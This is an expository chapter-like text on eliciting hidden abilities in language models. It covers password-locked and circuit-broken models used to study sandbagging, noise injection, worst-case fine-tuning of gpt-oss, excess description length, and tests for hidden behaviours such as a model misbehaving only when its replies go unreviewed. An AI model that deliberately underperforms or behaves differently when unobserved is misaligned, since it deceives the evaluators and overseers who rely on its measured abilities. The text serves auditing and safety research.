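An auditor may have good demonstrations for only part of what a model can do. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on 512 demonstrations from one subject and measured how much of the hidden ability they recovered in other subjects.

In mathematics, demonstrations from one area, such as geometry, worked about as well as demonstrations from all areas. Demonstrations of easy problems also unlocked the ability to solve hard ones. Recovery also carried over between MMLU subjects, though how much depended on the subject. The researchers also locked one model on both programming and mathematics, and found that demonstrations of either task improved performance on the other.

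Recovery in one subject still carried over to others when each subject had its own password. These locks were weaker to begin with, especially when the subjects were hard to tell apart, as with levels of difficulty in mathematics. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the model may represent correctness in general more prominently than correctness in biology alone.

These results are further evidence that the training revealed existing abilities. The programs contain no solutions to geometry problems, so if training on them restores the geometry score, the most plausible explanation is that the training weakened a lock that covered both programming and geometry.

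When the researchers left a subject out of the locking data, the model still gave weak answers in that subject, and unlocking it took about as many demonstrations as usual.

### Graded answers without demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can write a good answer, but a person or program can recognize one. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with reinforcement learning, using a right-or-wrong reward as in basic RLVR. One method, called expert iteration, repeats a simple cycle:

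1. The locked model answers 640 problems once each, without the password.
2. The software keeps the 64 best answers, choosing at random among equals.
3. It fine-tunes the model on those 64 answers and begins again.

After 50 cycles, the model had written 32,000 answers. Expert iteration and a repeated form of DPO recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes, as long as the model's visible performance was good enough at the start.

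A rough calculation shows why the locked model's initial accuracy matters. If the model gets 10% of its answers right, about 64 of the 640 answers in each cycle are correct, so nearly all of the answers it trains on are correct. If it gets 1% right, about 6 are correct and the other 58 training answers are wrong. Correct answers are still ten times as common in the training set as in the model's full output, so it can improve over many cycles. If it gets 0.1% right, about 53% of cycles contain no correct answer.

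Results in mathematics were worse when the locked model imitated the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, which could rarely solve a problem. When the model had learned to write random tokens in place of weak answers, expert iteration failed because there was nothing to reward.

Fine-tuning first on a few mediocre demonstrations, generated by the 7-billion-parameter Pythia, often led to high scores with less reinforcement learning. This combination may help an auditor whose demonstrations are too poor to bring out the whole ability by themselves, since the demonstrations only have to get the model to produce some correct answers that the reward can then reinforce.

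### A harder lock

A method that reveals a hidden ability in one kind of locked model may fail on another. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested password-locked models alongside a new kind designed to resist elicitation better. They built the new models with circuit-breaking, which trains a model so that its hidden states on chosen prompts move away from what they would normally be.

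They compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, two families of methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's hidden states as it runs.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. However, when the circuit-broken model had to write programs, only fine-tuning worked. Combining methods seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues conclude that evaluators should use fine-tuning when they can.

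The success of prompting on multiple-choice questions seems to contradict Greenblatt and colleagues' result with few-shot prompts, but differences between the locks may explain this. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their MMLU model to give weak answers after a solved example, and they point out that any recovery score depends on both the method and the strength of the lock.

A later comparison makes fine-tuning look less dependable. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tested both kinds of lock on Mistral models, some built from the base version and some from the instruction-tuned one. In prefilling, the tester writes the opening of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The figures are accuracy in percent after each method:

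| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Changing selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

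No method was best on all four models. The password-locked base model got 57.8% right after five solved examples, so it had at least that much ability, yet it got only 28.2% after fine-tuning of all its weights. Results also varied widely between runs, with a margin of ±17 points over five trials. An auditor who ran the fine-tuning only once could have badly underestimated this model.

It isn't clear why fine-tuning did so much worse here than in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments. The locks, tasks and training settings all differed, and Greenblatt and colleagues used test scores to choose how long to train. It is safest to treat a model's score after fine-tuning as a minimum for what it can do, so an auditor who tries several methods should go by the highest score.

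Steering failed in *The Elicitation Game*, but other methods that change hidden states may work. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that one such method matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On password-locked models released with earlier work, the method recovered 99% of the gap for the instruction-tuned Mistral and 94% for the base Mistral, but only 44% for Google's Gemma 2. Changing the hidden states in a random direction recovered almost nothing, so disturbing the lock does not by itself explain the method's success.

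### GPT-3.5 and chess

Natural examples of a hidden ability are harder to find, but GPT-3.5's chess ability is one. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), an Alignment Forum post, tested the chat version of the model with two layouts of the same game. In one, a single user message contained all the moves so far in standard chess notation. In the other, the moves alternated between user and assistant messages, as if the two were playing each other.

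The model had to supply the next move from a random point in a chess game. Before fine-tuning, it made an illegal move about 5% of the time with the best prompt and slightly more than 25% of the time with the worst. Adding examples of valid moves, or a statement that the model was playing black, after an instruction such as "You are a chess tutor" changed the results a great deal.

The experimenter then fine-tuned the model separately with each prompt, on the best of several sampled moves. The models trained with a single block of moves performed much alike and often chose the same move, however their instructions were worded. Those trained on alternating messages still made more illegal moves. Fine-tuning therefore removed most of the sensitivity to the instruction but not to the layout.

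The move-by-move models did not seem to use the same chess-playing process either. Even after fine-tuning, they chose the same move as the fine-tuned single-block models less often than the original chat model did with just a single-block prompt.

None of the fine-tuned chat models matched GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues text instead of chatting. Given the text of a game record, it made illegal moves 0.25% of the time as black and 0.1% as white. The post suggests that either the chat format or the chat training hurts the model's chess. If chat training damaged the ability, the remaining gap would not be a failure of elicitation.

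The post's original title, *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, was broader, and two commenters thought it overstated the result. One of them asked how much data the fine-tuning had used and suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service trained only a very small LoRA adapter, in which case stronger training might have closed the gap. GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge number of games in standard notation, so its dependence on one format may be unusually strong in chess.

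There is better support for the narrower claim that fine-tuning a model with one format does not show how well it could do with another. In one case the post describes, the starting format affected the share recovered in the formula above. An evaluator who had tried only alternating messages would not have known that a simple change of layout worked better.

Prompting later achieved with another model what fine-tuning had not achieved with this one. Willison (2024) describes tests by the blogger Dynomight, who got GPT-4o to play chess almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two most useful changes were adding three examples to the prompt and having the model repeat all the earlier moves before giving its own. Repeating the moves may have helped because it put the game record in the model's reply, directly before the next move, which is closer to the continuous text on which GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct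 did so well.

### How far a lock resembles a natural gap

The artificial gap between what a password-locked model can do and what it shows is easier to close than the gap in an ordinary model, partly because the locked model follows a simple rule. It gives good answers when the prompt contains the password and weak answers when it doesn't. An ordinary model that misreads a request or copies the style of a poor writer may be responding to many features of the prompt at once.

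- **Practice.** Most locked models had trained on good answers to the very task in question. A base model may have the parts of an ability without ever having used them together.
- **A useful starting point.** The weak answers came from a model that had learned to imitate good ones, so some of them were right. A natural failure may leave reinforcement learning with nothing to reward.
- **Late training.** The researchers usually added the lock by fine-tuning a finished model, and such changes may be shallow.

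Greenblatt and colleagues tested the effect of learning the lock late in training, using tiny models that applied a series of simple functions to four digits. In the locked state, half of the 32 functions did nothing. Models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that learned it by fine-tuning, but they still unlocked after a small number.

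Another experiment used a more natural lock. The researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English but badly in Spanish, with plain-text symbols instead of the usual mathematical notation. Training it on a few good Spanish solutions was then enough to make it answer correctly in Spanish, although it had seen none during locking. This training seems to have connected the model's existing mathematical ability to a new form of answer.

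The paper itself says that its results are less informative about accidental failures, where good answers may be less prominent in the model and recovery may need many more examples. Greenblatt and Roger's forum post on the paper, *Stress testing capability elicitation by training*, similarly describes the experiments as a useful check for accidental failures but a poor imitation of them. (The main concern of both was that a future model might hold back on purpose.)

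Earlier evidence supports this caution. A single demonstration was often enough to unlock competition mathematics in password-locked models, but Raghavendra and colleagues' Llama-3 model kept improving at school mathematics up to 7,500 training examples. If something like a password lock had caused its low score, a handful of examples should have recovered most of the missing performance. Either the ability was present but harder to reach, or the model learned some of it during training.

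A failed test on locked models is therefore more informative than a success. Recovering an ability that researchers know is present and well practised is an easy test, so if a method fails, there is little reason to trust it with a natural gap.

### Estimating the highest risk before release

Developers also use fine-tuning to estimate how dangerous a model could become, because a finished model often refuses harmful requests, and a refusal shows little about what the model knows. In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their results with LLaMA's demonstrations weaken the conclusions from that test, because training on a less capable model's demonstrations may leave part of the ability hidden.

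The question is more pressing for an open-weight model, since anyone can download it and train it further, and the developer can't take it back. In August 2025, before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how capable someone else could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the study in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined a skilled group with a computing budget in the millions of dollars that could train an existing model further but not build an equivalent one from scratch.

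No password would show the model's full ability, so they compared it with other models. Their main reference was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both areas. They also compared it with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used these comparisons to judge how capable the fine-tuned model was and how much it would add to what people could already download.

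In biology, further training raised scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and used a web browser. On one test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. Refusals can therefore hide an ability, much as a password lock does. On other tests, which asked models to find faults in laboratory procedures, the fine-tuned model still scored below the experts.

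In cybersecurity, training made little difference. The original model had not been refusing these tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them. Its failures came mostly from general weaknesses such as poor use of time, trouble with tools and giving up too early. More attempts raised the chance of at least one success, but the researchers estimated it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the hardest set.

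Overall, the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on OpenAI's own tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

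Both elicitation and teaching count in such a study, because someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't care whether training revealed its knowledge or added some. A password-locked model has all of the relevant ability from the start, so it can test only the elicitation part of the method. The researchers did not try to measure how much of the improvement came from teaching.

They give several reasons why the result may be too low. They had limited training data and simple tools, and they did not try further training on scientific text, which might have added knowledge. Several of the tests had margins of error of several points, and most of the tests measured harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

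The other open models received no comparable training, so the study underestimates what they could do. That makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it probably was, which strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little. But developers who rely on this kind of comparison could approve a long series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers therefore also have to consider the absolute level of risk.

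## Telling a revealed ability from a taught one

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their locked models had the hidden ability because they had put it there. With an ordinary model, nobody knows whether it has the ability. Suppose that two models get 25% on a four-option test, the score expected from guessing, and that fine-tuning on 100 examples raises both to 81%. They could have these same scores even if one already knew the subject and learned only what the test required, while the other learned the subject itself.

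Several groups have therefore tried to measure how much the training had to add, reasoning that a model needs little training to show an ability it already has.

### Training a handful of weights

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), a team led by Elizabeth Donoway trained a random subset of a model's parameters and kept the rest fixed. Training only 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. For comparison, LoRA can train 65,536 parameters for a single matrix. As the number of trained parameters grew, the share of the gap closed followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The pattern held across task types, model families and sizes, including reasoning models.

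A hundred 32-bit numbers take up 400 bytes. That is enough to store a short rule but hardly enough for the knowledge needed for a science exam, so most of what these models gained must already have been in the weights that stayed fixed.

The reasoning doesn't work as well in reverse. The counts are upper bounds on the number of parameters a task needs, and randomly chosen parameters may be badly placed, so the model may already have been able to do a task that takes a million of them. The top of the gap is also only the score after full fine-tuning, which may fall short of what the model can do.

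An even smaller intervention is to supply nothing at all. Tice et al. (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random noise to models' weights. This brought out the full performance of Mistral Large, with about 120 billion parameters, in a setting where it underperformed without any instruction to do so. Noise contains no information about the task, so it can't have taught the model anything. (Someone who tests 1,000 noisy copies and keeps the best does add a little information, but at most about 10 bits.)

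### Excess description length

The number of trained parameters is a crude measure, since one parameter may store a lot of information and another none. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) instead measures, in bits, the information that training takes from the examples. If a model gives the right answer a probability p, its loss on that example is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 2 bits, and 81% gives a loss of 0.3 bits.

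Excess description length, or EDL, is

EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n × L_test, summed over the n training examples

Here x_i is the question in example i, y_i is its answer, and θ_{i−1} stands for the weights just before the model learns from that example. The term ℓ is the loss at that moment, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, so answers the model gives a higher probability take fewer bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. At the end Bob has the trained model, and the sum in the formula is the number of bits Alice sent. If he needed the answers to n new questions, she would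 send another n × L_test bits. The difference between the two amounts measures how much information the model absorbed from the examples that also helps it answer new questions.

Applied to the two models above, this gives very different results. Both start with a loss of 2.0 bits and end with a loss of 0.3:

- The quick learner has losses of 2.0 on the first example, 0.6 on the second and 0.3 on the other 98. The sum is 32 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.3 = 30 leaves an EDL of 2 bits.
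- The slow learner's loss falls evenly from 2.0 to 0.3. The average is 1.15 and the sum 115 bits, so the EDL is 85 bits.

Two bits of information are enough to identify which of four familiar tasks a model faces, but too few to teach it a subject.

Memorization doesn't count toward EDL. If the answers are random, a model can memorize all 100 and still do no better on new questions, so it has learned nothing useful and the expected EDL is zero.

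A single example with a yes-or-no answer can sometimes rule out most interpretations of a task. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 interpretations, and only one of them makes the answer to the first question "yes". If the answer is "yes", the model gave it a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the loss is 10 bits and only that interpretation remains. Such examples are rare, and a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit on average. A worked solution with hundreds of tokens can give far more, as the results with password-locked models suggested.

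The measure is an average over the test questions, so it can understate rare abilities. If training teaches a model something that saves one bit on 1% of the questions, that adds only 0.01 bits per question to the improvement. Such an ability could matter a lot to someone assessing risk and still barely show up in the EDL.

EDL comes from the loss records of one training run, whereas Vergara-Browne and colleagues' task complexity depends on finding the shortest possible program.

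### How the pattern changes with more data

A single EDL value is hard to interpret because nobody has set a number of bits that separates revealing an ability from teaching one. Donoway and colleagues suggest looking at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows.

The invented learners show why this might help. Assume that their losses stay at 0.3 once they have reached it. The table gives EDL per example, in bits:

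| Training examples | Quick learner | Slow learner | Slow learner with a new answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The quick learner gets its 2 bits from the first two examples, so each further example lowers its EDL per example. After 10 examples, the slow learner has hardly improved, so its final loss is almost as high as its earlier losses. After 100, it has learned the task, and its EDL per example has risen almost tenfold. More data then teaches it nothing new, so its EDL per example falls.

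Real abilities may also consist of separate parts. Donoway and colleagues compare this to collecting a set of coupons. If a task needs many separate concepts, a model trained on only a few of them still fails most new questions, and each example helps more as the set nears completion.

The last column shows how an answer format can distort the measure. Suppose the training answers all begin with "The answer is", but the model initially predicts a bare number. The extra words add 10 bits to the first example and 2 to the second, and after that the model predicts them. The slow learner is still being taught the task as before, but its EDL per example now falls steadily, like the quick learner's. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer itself. That is simple for a sum, but in a long worked solution it may be hard to tell format tokens from reasoning tokens.

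*Bits That Count* (2026) reports experiments with EDL on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and multi-step reasoning. It finds that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably. In many cases, a few bits from one example are enough to reveal the ability. Donoway and colleagues report that with more data, EDL per token fell steadily when the model already had the ability, and rose at first when it did not. The models included Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and a model of about a billion parameters named for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

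By themselves, these findings could be circular. If researchers call an ability latent because the model needed few examples, they cannot then count it as a finding that latent abilities need few examples. They need separate evidence of whether the model already had the ability.

In a controlled test, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then measured how much information it took from training on the target task. The earlier training reduced this amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and changed the pattern from one typical of teaching to one typical of elicitation. Because the researchers created the difference in prior knowledge themselves, this is the best evidence that EDL responds to what a model already knows, though arithmetic is tidier than most abilities people want to test. As a second check, they shuffled the answers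 at random, and EDL dropped to nearly zero.

The experiments also suggest when LoRA will fall behind full fine-tuning. This happened once EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for abilities the model already had, and only above about 1 bit for new ones. With 65,536 trained parameters, the limits would be 655 to 6,554 bits for existing abilities and over 65,000 for new ones. Donoway and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for these limits. If the limits hold up, they could help show whether too small an adapter limited performance in a case like GPT-3.5's chess.

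### What fine-tuning changes inside a small model

These measures rely only on the network's behavior. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of models small and simple enough that they knew exactly which abilities each one had.

In their main experiment, a small transformer learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, among other tasks. They then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some or all of the fine-tuning strings, b occurred exactly once more than the letter a, so the model could get those strings right by counting the letter a, which it could already do, and adding one.

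Models that had little training in counting b before fine-tuning used this shortcut. They did well on new strings where the shortcut worked and badly on the rest. Models that had more of this training learned to count b properly, as long as the shortcut failed on some of the training strings.

When the fine-tuning used a low learning rate (small changes to the weights at each step), deleting just 5 to 15 neurons made the shortcut-taking models good at counting a's again and worse at the new task. The researchers could also still read the count of a's from the hidden states with a simple linear formula. They call what fine-tuning adds a "wrapper", a thin covering over an ability that remains intact.

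The researchers then trained the models back towards the original task. A model that already had an ability well suited to the new task began doing well on the old one again after 100 to 1,000 steps. A model that had relied on the shortcut took about 3,000 steps to recover. A control model that had first learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to count a's perfectly. So in the shortcut case, the old ability saved only about a third of the steps, less than the word "wrapper" suggests.

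A second experiment used models that write short children's stories. The researchers trained them to stop writing stories with a plot twist, and then trained them to write twists again. The control model had never seen stories with a twist. In the runs below, all three models began at the same level, which makes the comparison fair. The figures are the percentage of stories with a twist:

| Steps of retraining | Twists removed, first run | Twists removed, second run | Never saw twists |
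|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 56 | 44 | 31 |
| 300 | 69 | 81 | 44 |
| 3,000 | 75 | 81 | 81 |

The two runs used different learning rates. The three models differed in how quickly they learned to write a twist. An evaluator who looked only at the first row would have thought them equally unable to write one, and an evaluator who looked only at the last row would have found little difference between them.

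Most of this evidence concerns abilities that fine-tuning had hidden, though developers usually want it to do the opposite. It still supports the view that fine-tuning tends to reuse what the model already has. But Jain and colleagues found exceptions. A higher learning rate could change the network's calculation more deeply, and some models that had counted b badly learned to do it during fine-tuning. The models in their study were also tiny, and a large model has many more abilities that a new task could build on.

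### Abilities that a stronger model will have

A model may also lack an ability now but be close to acquiring it. On some benchmarks, models score no better than chance until their pretraining reaches a certain point, and then start to improve. Researchers call this emergence. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task moves this point towards weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further. (Charlie Snell also led the 2022 work on context distillation.)

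They used copies of the open OpenLLaMA models saved at many stages of pretraining, and described the scores with

score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

L is the model's pretraining loss, so a lower L means a stronger model. B is the score at chance, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. E(D) is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is how steeply the score rises from there. The researchers fitted k, α, C and the other constants to the results of many fine-tuning runs. They then set D to the small number of examples in a few-shot prompt to predict when a model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

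Researchers predicted the point at which stronger models began to succeed on four benchmarks, using only 3-billion-parameter models that performed at or near chance when prompted. Every prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On the MMLU exam and school mathematics, they could make these predictions from models trained with about a quarter of the computing power needed for success, but the other two tasks required models trained with about half. On APPS, a hard programming benchmark, even the largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of the problems when prompted. They predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, but no Llama 2 model was that large, so they could not check this prediction.

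Snell and colleagues ask, but do not settle, whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have brought about. Their results make a sharp answer look unlikely. As pretraining continues, a model needs less and less fine-tuning data to perform above chance, until a few examples in the prompt are enough, and the ability does not suddenly change from absent to latent at any point in this process.

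### Hidden behaviours and control models

The same reasoning applies to things a model can obviously do but hardly ever does. Any capable chatbot could write an insult, but an auditor wants to know whether some unusual prompt would lead it to write one.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, proposed a test that doesn't require finding the prompt. They fine-tune the model for 100 steps on open examples of the unwanted behaviour, but allow only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters to change. Then they compute

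recovered elicitability = behaviour score with fraction p / behaviour score with all of them

A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts should need fewer parameters to show it everywhere. What counts as few depends on the model and the behaviour, so the result means little without a comparison. Kane and colleagues use control models of similar size that, as far as anyone knows, lack the behaviour. They also train the same model on control datasets for other behaviours it isn't known to have.

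The cleanest comparison used five pairs of models built from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair behaved badly, for example by leaving out an obvious danger, but only when the developer's standing instructions implied that nobody would review its replies. The other model, the control, was trained with the same instructions but always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks failed to tell the models in a pair apart. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters succeeded, because in all five pairs the model with the hidden behaviour learned to show it more generally than the control did.

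Training too few parameters teaches neither model anything, and training too many teaches both the behaviour. For most of the pairs, training 3% to 10% of the parameters separated the two models best, but for a model that skipped part of its work, the best range was 10% to 50%. An auditor who doesn't know the answer in advance has to try a range of fractions.

Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Other researchers had searched extensively and found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's parameters trained, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

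This result agrees well with the search, but it comes from one model and three behaviours, and some behaviours may simply be harder to learn. Dividing by the result of full training only partly corrects for that difference. The thresholds are also unstable. Recovering Gemma 3's distressed tone required 15% to 25% of the parameters in one experiment and only 5% in another. Kane and colleagues say they have not established how often the method gives a false alarm or misses a hidden behaviour. The method also requires examples of the behaviour, so it can only test for behaviours that researchers already suspect.

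### How far the distinction holds

Researchers can use control models to say that one model needed less training than another, but none of these methods gives an absolute amount that separates revealing an ability from teaching it. Even the lesson in multiplication only reduced the information needed for the target task, by a factor that varied tenfold.

The EDL also depends on the training method. If the software updates the quick learner's weights after every 10 examples instead of after each one, and each update helps as much as before, the first 10 examples all have a loss of 2.0 and the next 10 a loss of 0.6. The EDL is then 10 × 1.7 + 10 × 0.3 = 20 bits instead of 2, even though the model, data and final score are the same. The learning rate and the order of the examples matter too. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence informative, since some training methods extract information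 more efficiently than others, but it also means that EDL figures from different training set-ups are not comparable.

The choice of data has a similar effect. Suppose half of a mathematics test is addition, which a model already knows, and half is a kind of algebra that is new to it. The EDL for the whole test mixes a revealed ability with a taught one, and it changes with the proportions of the two. Most real tasks are mixed in this way. A model that writes a program from a description may know the programming language well but misread the description and lack one of the algorithms it needs.

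Another difficulty is that EDL counts each example's loss only once, however often the model trains on it afterwards. With enough practice, a model can develop a new ability from a little information, as a chess program does when it learns from wins and losses. EDL also can't yet settle the dispute about reinforcement learning on checkable answers, because Donoway and colleagues have worked out EDL only for supervised fine-tuning.
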